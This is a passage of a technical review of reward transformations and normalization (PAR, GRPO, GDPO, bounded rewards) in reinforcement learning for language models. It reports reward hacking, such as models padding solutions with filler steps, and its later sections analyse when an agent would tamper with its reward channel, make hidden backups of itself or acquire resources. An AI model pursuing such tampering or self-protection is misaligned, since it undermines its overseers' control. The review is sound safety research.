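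PAR has a smaller effect under GRPO, which fits the critic explanation. But GRPO's normalization also cancels the scale of the rewards. For a group of two answers with leads of 4 and 8, the normalized advantages are −1 and +1 with or without PAR. The smaller effect would therefore also appear if PAR worked by shrinking the reward or flattening high scores. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows more generally that a bounded reward can still dominate the advantages.

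Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, was a strong competitor to PAR. On Llama3.1-8B it reached a win rate of about 74%, well above that of PAR with GRPO. Fu and colleagues tested only dialogue, so it is unknown whether PAR helps with reasoning tasks.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A bounded score rules out one failure completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can stop training from raising the error instead of the quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

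How much a policy can raise its average score while staying close to the original model depends on how often extreme scoring errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Suppose that this probability is 1/t³ under the original model, so a score above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that produces answers that score this high one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02.

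A more extreme policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers again raises the average score by at least about 10, with an even smaller divergence of about 0.0003. The average score can therefore grow without limit while the KL penalty approaches zero. If the huge scores are errors, the true quality of the answers hardly changes.

This trick doesn't work with a light-tailed distribution. If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t), the first policy would have a divergence of about 10 instead of 0.02. If scores are limited to between 0 and 1, changing one answer in a thousand can raise the average by at most 0.001. Both PAR and the log-sigmoid prevent catastrophic Goodhart because the trick works only with very high scores and both curves have a ceiling.

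Applying the sigmoid to the average score would not be enough, because a policy trained to maximize sigmoid(average score) minus a KL penalty can still reach a huge average through a few answers with extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues show that, when the errors are heavy-tailed, every nearly optimal policy for this objective is about as useful as the initial policy.

Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, although the results for random token strings were less clear with the larger reward model. They also searched for the highest-scoring strings. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. They could not search every string,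 so more extreme scores may exist.

The failures that Fu and colleagues observed also look different from catastrophic Goodhart. A policy with catastrophic Goodhart would give ordinary answers almost all the time and win about half of its comparisons with the original model. The policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of its comparisons, so nearly all its answers were worse than the original model's. PAR's success in that experiment is therefore not evidence that it solved a heavy-tail problem.

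Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty works well if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of answer quality. They doubt that real errors are independent, since features that inflate the reward may also make answers worse. Even if errors average zero at every level of quality, when they are large only for mediocre answers, selecting for ever higher scores mostly finds mediocre answers with large errors. A sigmoid cannot correct this because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

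Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where real profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping would remove the agent's incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

### Combining several rewards

Developers often want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each. Adding the raw scores lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. Applying a sigmoid to each score before adding them limits this, because the sigmoid flattens at the top, so raising an already high score adds little to the total.

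Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tried the idea in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, using small grid worlds where an agent had one objective for performance and one for safety. Their main curve grows logarithmically for gains and falls exponentially for losses. In a task where dropped bottles break, an agent using this curve learned faster than one using an earlier threshold-based method.

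For language models, the log-sigmoid has a natural interpretation. Wang and colleagues add the two transformed scores,

ln P(helpful) + ln P(harmless) = ln(P(helpful) × P(harmless)).

If the two judgments are independent for a given answer, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in both respects, so addition works as a logical "and". In the paper's example, one answer beats the references on each property with probability 0.9, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores have the same sum for both answers, but the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the transformed reward favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

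Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it beat the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in reinforcement learning and when they sampled up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest combined reward. The advantage appeared even for policies close to the original model, where there was little reward hacking, so the improvement there probably came from the logical "and". Farther from the original model, the raw sum also suffered from reward hacking, and the gap widened.

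In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) base their transformation on the Inada conditions from economics, which describe a person who values the first piece of bread a great deal and each further piece less. Their Inada transformation sets a threshold for an acceptable score. The curve is steeper below the threshold and flattens above it. With the settings they chose, a score r becomes ln(r + 1) if it is positive and 2r if it is negative. The curve is concave but has no upper bound.

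The transformation was applied only to the harmlessness score, not to helpfulness. An answer that scores 3 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness has a raw total of 2, the same as an answer that scores 1 on both. After the transformation, the totals are 1 and 1.69, so the more harmless answer scores higher.

The test compared Gemma 2B models trained on the transformed rewards and on the plain sum, with a larger Gemma model as the judge. The judge rated the transformed-reward model more harmless in 34% of cases and less harmless in 11%, with ties in the rest. The paper's headline figure of 75% excludes ties. The two models were about equally helpful. The model trained on the plain sum had learned to pad its answers with disclaimers. For example, when asked about hot dog toppings, it replied with pleasantries and a reminder that it was not a doctor.

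Maura-Rivero and colleagues then removed each half of the curve. The preference rates below count a tie with the plain sum as half a win.

| Curve for harmlessness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper below the threshold, flatter above it | 61% | 52% |
| Only steeper below | 57% | 59% |
| Only flatter above | 57% | 27% |

At least for this model, most of the improvement came from the steeper penalty for harmful answers, not from flattening high scores. Flattening high scores without the steeper penalty made the model much less helpful, because it often avoided answering. This result is odd, since flattening should lower the reward for needless caution, and the paper doesn't explain it.

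Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) presented the work again at a workshop in May 2026, with the same main results and the same small model. They had named larger models as an open question in 2025.

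## Dividing rewards by their spread within a group: GRPO

When a program can check a language model's answers, for example by running the model's code or comparing its result with a known solution, training needs no reward model. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the most popular method for learning from such rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 as a variant of PPO that needs no value network.

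For each prompt, GRPO does four things:

1. It samples a group of answers from the current policy and scores each one.
2. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each score.
3. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation.
4. It uses the resulting number as the advantage of every token in the answer.

Suppose a group has eight answers. If four pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of +1 and each failing answer gets −1. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing.

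Subtracting the mean is a standard way to reduce noise in the updates. The division in the third step is more controversial because each prompt gets its own divisor.

### Which prompts count most

Suppose the current policy solves a prompt with probability p, and let g be the ordinary policy-gradient update, which moves the network's weights in the direction that raises p fastest. A reward that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, GRPO's average update is therefore

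g / √(p(1 − p)).

The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2 when the policy solves the prompt half the time, 3.3 at success rates of 10% or 90%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. A small improvement on a very hard or very easy prompt therefore counts about five times as much as an equal improvement on one it solves half the time. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO maximizes the average over prompts of 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is this weight, instead of the average of p.

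Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they can rank less successful policies differently. Suppose a change to the network raises the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 2% and lowers it on another from 50% to 47%. The change lowers the average success rate, which is the objective without the division. But it raises GRPO's objective, which gains 0.083 on the first prompt and loses 0.060 on the second. Pop-Art's separate scales for each game create the same kind of trade-off between tasks.

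The effect is weaker in small groups. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact weight for any group size, which is the average within-group standard deviation divided by p(1 − p). The table gives some values.

| Answers per group | Weight at a 50% success rate | Weight at 1% or 99% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
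| Very many | 2.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

In groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't favor any difficulty, because the standard deviation is always 0.5 when the two rewards differ. In groups of eight, a prompt with a 1% success rate gets no correct answer 92% of the time. When it does get one, that answer's advantage is at most 2.65, whereas it would be 9.95 if calculated with the prompt's true mean and standard deviation. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, among groups with mixed results, GRPO generally underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts and overestimates it on sufficiently easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

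### A bias or a better step size?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the unequal weights as a "question-level difficulty bias". It also criticizes the original GRPO for dividing each answer's update by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. This weaker penalty on long wrong answers may explain part of the growth in answer length during such training. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by spread and the division by length.

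Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose the step size. An update uses the slope of the success rate at the current weights, so it can overshoot if the slope changes quickly. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the slope can change only slowly when the success rate p is close to 0 or 1. A larger step is therefore safe on very hard and very easy prompts, and dividing by the standard deviation produces one because the standard deviation is small on those prompts.

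The proof of faster learning assumes that each prompt has only one correct answer and that updates on different prompts don't interfere. Its guarantee is stronger than the one for updates without the division if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. If all prompts had the same success rate, the analysis would show an advantage for the division only if that rate were below 20% or above 80%.

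In experiments on school math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO and updates without the division performed equally well at first. After 300 training steps, GRPO's training accuracy was higher by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the division made no clear difference over three runs. It seemed to help the larger model on harder problems, but that test had only one run.

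The criticism and the defense are compatible, because the unequal weights can speed up learning and still lead to a different compromise when the model can't solve every prompt. Ge and colleagues themselves cite Bereket and Leskovec's finding that removing the division can improve the calibration of a model's predicted probabilities but slows training.

Even with equal weights, prompts differ in their influence on training, because a policy's success rate responds less to training when it is near 0 or 1. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the total influence of a prompt with success rate p on the update is proportional to p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO and to √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO. Both are highest at 50%. A prompt with a 1% success rate has 4% of the influence of a half-solved prompt under Dr. GRPO and 20% under GRPO. The division therefore gives extreme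 prompts more relative influence than they have in undivided training, but still less than half-solved prompts.

Decugis and colleagues found that this emphasis on half-solved prompts affects how much a model gains from repeated attempts. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Dr. GRPO raised success on a single attempt, but mostly by improving on problems the model already solved fairly often. Failures declined more slowly with additional attempts, with the power-law exponent falling from 0.39 to 0.34. Methods that gave more weight to hard problems kept the exponent at 0.37 to 0.39. The comparison did not include GRPO, but judging by its weights, it should fall between Dr. GRPO and these methods.

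### When rewards are not pass or fail

Yang and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the division changes only the size of each prompt's average update, not its direction. They also show that the direction can change when rewards take more than two values.

In the counterexample, a policy chooses with equal probability among three answers that earn rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 4/3, so the middle answer is slightly below average. Ordinary training changes the three answers' scores in the network in the proportions −4, −1 and +5. GRPO with groups of two changes them in the proportions −2, 0 and +2. The middle answer's score does not change because that answer earns more than one alternative and less than the other.

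In a group of two answers, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between their rewards and leaves only its sign. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1. Any increasing transformation of the reward, including PAR's sigmoid, therefore has no effect in groups of two.

When rewards are random, GRPO can favor the answer with the lower average reward. Suppose answer A always earns 1, while answer B earns 10 with probability 40% and otherwise 0, for an average of 4. In a group of two with one of each, A scores higher 60% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and B's is −0.2. Groups with two copies of the same answer have no net effect. Training therefore moves steadily toward A and gives up three quarters of the available reward. The result would be the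 same if B's reward were a million instead of 10.

Without the division, A's advantage would be half the difference between its reward and B's. That is +0.5 when B earns nothing and −4.5 when B earns 10. The average would be −1.5, so training would move toward B.

Larger groups weaken the effect because their standard deviations vary less from group to group. In a group of two, the divisor is small when B earns nothing and large when B earns 10, which cancels the size of B's prize. In a very large group, the divisor is nearly constant, so dividing by it nearly preserves the relative sizes of gains and losses. If the policy is equally likely to choose A or B, the divisor is about 3.8, and the average advantages are −0.4 for A and +0.4 for B.

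Each number in the table is the total advantage of the A answers in a group, divided by the group size and averaged over groups. A positive number means the average update for this policy favors A.

| Answers per group | Update toward A |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.050 |
| 3 | +0.035 |
| 4 | +0.004 |
| 5 | −0.028 |
| Very many | −0.199 |

A group of five is large enough here only because the policy tries B half the time. If it tries B 1% of the time, a group of eight rarely contains more than one B. That single B still scores below the A answers 60% of the time, and when it does win, the division still cancels the size of its reward. Training then makes B even rarer. The policy needs groups that usually contain several B answers to learn that B is better, which puts rare strategies with occasional large rewards at a particular disadvantage.

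### The policy that GRPO converges to

The original GRPO also has a KL penalty. Under the usual KL-penalized objective, the best policy is proportional to ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), but Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO produces a different kind of policy.

GRPO replaces the reward with the normalized advantage. It also estimates the KL penalty by averaging a formula over answers from the previous policy. This average gives the correct value of the KL divergence when the old and new policies are equal. But the formula's gradient, which training uses, is the gradient of the reverse divergence, the average of log(ref/policy) over answers from the reference policy.

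The result follows from a balance. Giving answer y slightly more probability gains its average advantage A(y), while the penalty rises by β × (1 − ref(y)/p(y)) per unit of probability. At a policy where training stops, these must be equal, so

p(y) = ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β).

A(y) is the average advantage of y in groups sampled from the final policy, so both sides of the equation depend on that policy.

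For example, suppose the reference policy chooses between two answers and gives the better one 10% of the time. Vojnovic and Yun mention β = 0.04 as the default in the TRL library. With this β, the usual objective would raise the better answer's probability to only about 12% if its reward were 0.01 higher than the other's, and to almost 100% if its reward were 1 higher. GRPO with groups of two raises it to 96% in both cases.

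When rewards are random, the final probability of each answer depends on how often it beats the other. In the example of A and B, if the reference policy gives each answer a 50% probability, a policy trained using GRPO with groups of two chooses A 91% of the time. A policy trained with the usual objective would choose B almost every time.

In very large groups, GRPO is even less constrained by the reference policy. With deterministic rewards and β = 0.04, the better of two answers gets a probability of at least 99.8%. Many recent systems remove the penalty. Dao and colleagues, for example, set β to 0 but keep the division by the standard deviation. They leave testing GRPO without that division to future work.

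### Normalizing several rewards separately

Developers often add up several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for following a required format. If each reward is 0 or 1, an answer's total can be 0, 1 or 2. In a group of two answers, GRPO gives the same advantages to totals of 0 and 2 as to totals of 0 and 1, even though an answer with a total of 2 met both goals and an answer with a total of 1 met only one.

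*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. An answer that wins on both rewards then gets twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward and ties on the other. A final normalization over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

They tested this method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), on models learning to call external tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Each group had four answers. The table gives averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

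| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller, 40.87% against 39.20% in accuracy and 82.23% against 81.64% in format.

The run without the division learned to call tools about as accurately as GRPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A likely reason is that the correctness reward has a larger scale than the format reward. If one answer in a group of four is fully correct and the others get the lowest correctness score, the correct answer's advantage before division is 4.5. If all four are equally correct and only one has the right format, that answer's advantage is 0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both into 1.73, so format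 counts as much as correctness when the answers in a group differ in only one of the two.

Separate normalization also changes the objective. A developer who gives correctness a wider range because it matters more must add explicit weights after normalization to keep that emphasis. Even these weights did not always work. When Liu and colleagues trained models to solve math problems within a length limit, reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and the models still learned the easy goal first. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

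GDPO doesn't help with the choice between A and B because there is only one reward. With groups of two, it would still preserve only which answer scored higher.

### How a tiny bonus took over training

When the rewards in a group differ only slightly, dividing by their spread makes those differences large. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* avoided this problem by never dividing by less than 1. GRPO usually adds only a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

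*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* demonstrates the danger with language-model agents in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. The agent also had to predict features of its next observation, and at each step it received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These changes mostly cancel over an episode, so the total bonus could never exceed 0.1.

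The bonus resembles potential shaping, but the usual guarantee doesn't apply because the potential depended on the agent's predictions as well as the state. Even so, a bonus of at most 0.1 seems harmless next to a reward of 10.

A small bonus can do harm when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose four failed attempts have bonuses of 0.02, 0, 0 and 0. Their normalized advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as if the first attempt had completed the task and the others had earned nothing. Making the bonus ten times smaller does not change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

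The effect was even stronger in the experiment because the software normalized rewards over all the steps in a group, up to about 200, instead of over four episodes. Individual advantages in failed groups reached 7 to 9 whether the bonus coefficient was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01.

Agents learned to stay in situations they could predict. This made them fail more tasks, which produced more groups where only the bonus mattered. Eventually they predicted perfectly, used all 50 steps, and completed no tasks. The paper names this outcome after the "dark room" problem, the puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just sit in the dark.

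The table gives average success rates near the end of training for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the bonus | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% |
| GRPO with the bonus, ignoring groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus, without the division | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without the division | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, and the bonus then had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse, because the two runs with the bonus differed only in that setting. Most of these results come from single runs, but the same collapse occurred in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Larger groups help when rewards are random, but they did not help here because the rewards within a larger group of failures still differ only by the bonus.

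Normalizing the two rewards separately, as GDPO does, prevented the complete collapse but still gave worse results than having no bonus. Switching off the division after an agent had collapsed didn't help, because the agent no longer completed any tasks and so had no successes to learn from.

For the agent to get stuck, the bonus also had to be something it could pursue. Success fell to 23.4% when random numbers with the same spread replaced the bonus, but the agent did not get stuck. The amplified noise slowed learning without giving the agent a wrong goal.

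### Noise in groups with similar rewards

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in other agent tasks. They sorted prompts by how much the rewards varied within each group. Prompts whose rewards barely varied still produced sizable updates, which carried almost no useful information. The agents drifted toward stock reasoning that looked varied but hardly depended on the task.

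Their explanation is that when rewards barely differ, the KL penalty and entropy bonus dominate the update and push the policy in the same way regardless of the prompt. This doesn't depend on dividing by the standard deviation, but the division should add to the noise, since it turns rewards of 0.501 and 0.499 into +1 and −1 in a group of two.

To fix this, they train only on the prompts whose rewards vary most. The table shows the best success rates for a 3-billion-parameter model, with the change due to filtering in parentheses. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, FrozenLake is a navigation game on slippery ice, and the other two are math tasks.

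| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.1% (+9.0) | 12.1% (−0.4) |
| FrozenLake | 70.9% (−3.0) | 23.2% (+0.6) |
| MetaMathQA | 91.2% (+1.2) | 91.2% (+1.4) |
| Countdown | 95.7% (+2.2) | 96.5% (+1.4) |

Filtering helped GRPO more than Dr. GRPO on average, which would make sense if the division amplifies noise, but nearly all of that difference comes from Sokoban. In FrozenLake, GRPO did far better than Dr. GRPO, the opposite of what we would expect if the division were simply harmful. The division can amplify rare but useful differences as well as meaningless ones.

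Large variation in reward isn't always useful, either. Wang and colleagues made movement in FrozenLake increasingly random. Filtering helped when up to half of the movement was random, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%, where differences in reward mostly reflected luck.

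## Whether bounded rewards reduce the incentive to tamper with the reward

A pass-or-fail reward depends only on whether a language model's final answer is right, so it doesn't show which steps of the reasoning helped. To give more guidance, some developers add a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution for correctness, usually from 0 to 1. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a policy can severely exploit these scores even though none can exceed 1.

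Researchers used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on math problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step also earned its own score. The model learned to add short steps that contributed nothing, such as "Step ready", "Step nothing" and a step with only an emoji. These filler steps scored about 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the model could add any number of them. One solution scored 146 points in total, which takes at least 142 steps.

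Gao and colleagues tested two ways to stop this. If s is the score of a step, their "Clip" rule replaces it with

min(s − η, 0),

where η is a chosen threshold. Their "Delta" rule pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the reward for the final answer already covers it.

The table compares a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 with the same solution followed by 100 filler steps that score 0.15 each. It leaves out the reward for the final answer.

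| Rule | Three steps | With 100 filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.6 | 17.6 |
| Each score capped at 0.5 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Clip, with η = 0.5 | 0 | −35 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Capping each step's score hardly helps, because the policy can still raise its total reward by adding steps. Clip prevents this by capping each score and then subtracting the cap, so no step can earn more than 0. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so the intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping. The total reward from any step onward is then that step's own score plus the reward for the final answer, so the model gains nothing by writing more steps.

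The next table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer and raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Final answer and normalized step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Final answer and normalized step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
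| Final answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer and both rules | 31.4% |

Normalizing the scores only delayed the collapse. Using the two rules together prevented it, but improved accuracy only slightly over the final-answer reward alone. Accuracy rose for five of six models, each time by less than one percentage point. When the models sampled their answers at random, all six improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

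### The argument for a cap

Adding filler steps exploited the scoring without changing it. A more capable agent might tamper with the reward itself, for example by editing the program that computes it. A cap on the reward seems to make this less attractive, because the agent can then get no more reward by tampering than it can by doing the task as intended.

Suppose honest work earns an agent a reward of 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise. The agent can instead try to seize the reward channel, which earns M with probability q and 0 otherwise. On average, honest work earns 0.95 and tampering earns qM, so the agent tampers if qM is more than 0.95. If rewards cannot exceed 1, it tampers only if q is more than 0.95.

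The table shows how likely success has to be before tampering becomes the better choice.

| Transformation | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | About one in a million |
| ln(reward + 1) | 14% | 4.8% |
| Capped at 1 | 95% | 95% |

If rewards are capped, a tampered reward above the cap is worth no more to the agent than one at the cap, so only the chance of success matters. Logarithmic squashing has no upper bound, so a large enough reward still justifies a tampering attempt with any nonzero chance of success.

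The argument depends on four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by the average reward it expects to receive, including reward from tampering.
2. Honest work usually earns close to the maximum.
3. A failed attempt costs the agent the reward it could have earned honestly.
4. The cap covers everything the agent can gain, and tampering can't remove it.

If honest work on a hard task succeeds only 10% of the time, tampering is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 10%. PAR has the same weakness, since its flat region reduces the incentive to tamper only if honest answers can reach it. An agent that has already failed at the task has no reward left to lose, so it will tamper however small the chance of success.

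The consequences of failure matter just as much. Suppose an agent that fails to tamper with its reward can go back to honest work unless someone catches it. If people catch every failed attempt, the agent needs a 95% chance of success for tampering to be worthwhile. If they catch 10% of failures, it needs 66%, and at 1% it needs only 16%. If they catch none, any chance of success is enough, even with the cap. A cap therefore makes monitoring more effective but can't replace it.

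Whether the last premise holds depends on where the cap is. If the cap is code in the reward channel, an agent that takes control of the channel could delete it. But an agent whose own evaluation of outcomes is capped would gain nothing by removing the cap, because it would judge that plan by its current evaluation.

### More time and more certainty

Even if each reward is capped, an agent that keeps control of the reward channel may still collect a large total. With a discount factor of 0.99, receiving 1 at every step forever is worth 100. If honest work offers only a single reward of 1, the chance of success needed to make tampering worthwhile falls from 95% to 0.95%, the same as for an uncapped reward of 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, it falls to 0.095%. As in the filler-step problem, the agent gains by accumulating reward over more steps, here by surviving longer rather than by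 adding reasoning steps.

The problem is smaller if honest work also continues forever. An agent that earns 0.95 per step honestly would again need a 95% chance of success for tampering to match honest work. For tasks that end, the designer has to cap the total return instead of each reward.

Even a cap on total reward leaves the agent a reason to make its reward more certain. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always prefers checking again to stopping, because it can never be completely sure. Such an agent could keep taking resources even as each check adds less certainty.

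An agent with a capped reward can still gain by guarding its reward channel. If the cap is 1 and the agent is 99% sure of receiving it, raising that probability to 99.9% adds 0.009 to its expected reward. The gain is tiny, but an agent that maximizes expected reward will guard the channel whenever doing so reduces its reward elsewhere by less than that.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* why an agent might care about the channel that delivers its reward. If people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfies them. No observation can refute this, because the reward always accompanies whatever else pleased them. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that,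 under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. A cap on the reward would not obviously prevent this, since the agent could use the energy to protect a bounded reward.

How much this objection matters depends on whether the agent can gain certainty safely. An agent that already succeeds 95% of the time can raise its expected reward by at most 5% of the maximum reward, so it should reject any plan with more than a 5% chance of losing everything. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time, that threshold falls to 0.1%. A cap therefore discourages a reliable agent from risky attempts to take control, but not from low-risk precautions such as making a hidden backup of itself.

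A penalty for effort could stop the agent from taking these precautions. If each further action reduced the reward by 0.01, an agent that was 99% sure of its reward would have no reason to continue. But the penalty would be part of the reward, so the agent might be able to remove it by tampering. *Superintelligence 12* also mentions short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill as ways to make large investments in resources less worthwhile.

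### Where zero lies

The argument for a cap assumes that a failed attempt to tamper ends in the worst outcome, a reward of 0. Whether 0 is the worst outcome depends on whether rewards can be negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows this for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, but no real computer could run it.

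The probabilities AIXI assigns to all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that no observation will come because the agent has died. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes its return, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0.

An agent of this kind that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some alternative has a positive value, but it will seek death if all rewards are negative. Both ranges are bounded, and subtracting a constant turns the first into the second. Ordinary agents can show the same reversal when ending an episode always counts as 0, for the same reason that a constant bonus made the mining robot stand still.

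Subtracting 1 from every reward also reverses the result of the tampering example. Honest work now earns 0 with probability 95% and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.05, while successful tampering earns 0. If a failed attempt leads to shutdown, which still counts as 0, tampering has a higher expected reward than honest work at any chance of success. The cap still limits what tampering can earn, but shutdown no longer deters the agent. Clip puts the same effect to good use by discouraging longer answers.

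Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, since an agent that became capable enough to shut itself down would do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to shut down would be difficult.

They also show that AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it follows eventually approaches 0, whatever the true danger is. AIXI never observes its own death, so each dangerous step it survives makes a safe environment look more likely. It may still believe that an action it has never tried would be fatal. The threat of shutdown might therefore deter a first attempt at tampering but become a weaker deterrent with each attempt the agent survives.

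### Flaws that pay reliably

A cap on reward is most useful against tampering that is unlikely to succeed but would yield a huge reward. Many flaws in reward functions instead offer a modest gain that is almost certain. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. It also describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

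In this model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A state is corrupt if the two differ. The measure of performance is regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy that knows the environment.

Without restrictions on the corruption, no agent can do well in every case. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it averages a true reward of 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. So no policy can reduce the worst-case regret below half its highest possible value.

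Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most two states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common, and that the agent can reach and stay in any state that might be corrupt. Even so, they constructed environments in which an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose almost all the reward available. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that tries to infer the true rewards does just as badly in the worst case, because it can't tell from its observations whether the state it prefers is corrupt.

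This worst-case result shows that bounded rewards alone can't prevent such losses, because a corrupt state only has to appear slightly more rewarding than the uncorrupted alternatives. It doesn't show that such losses are typical.

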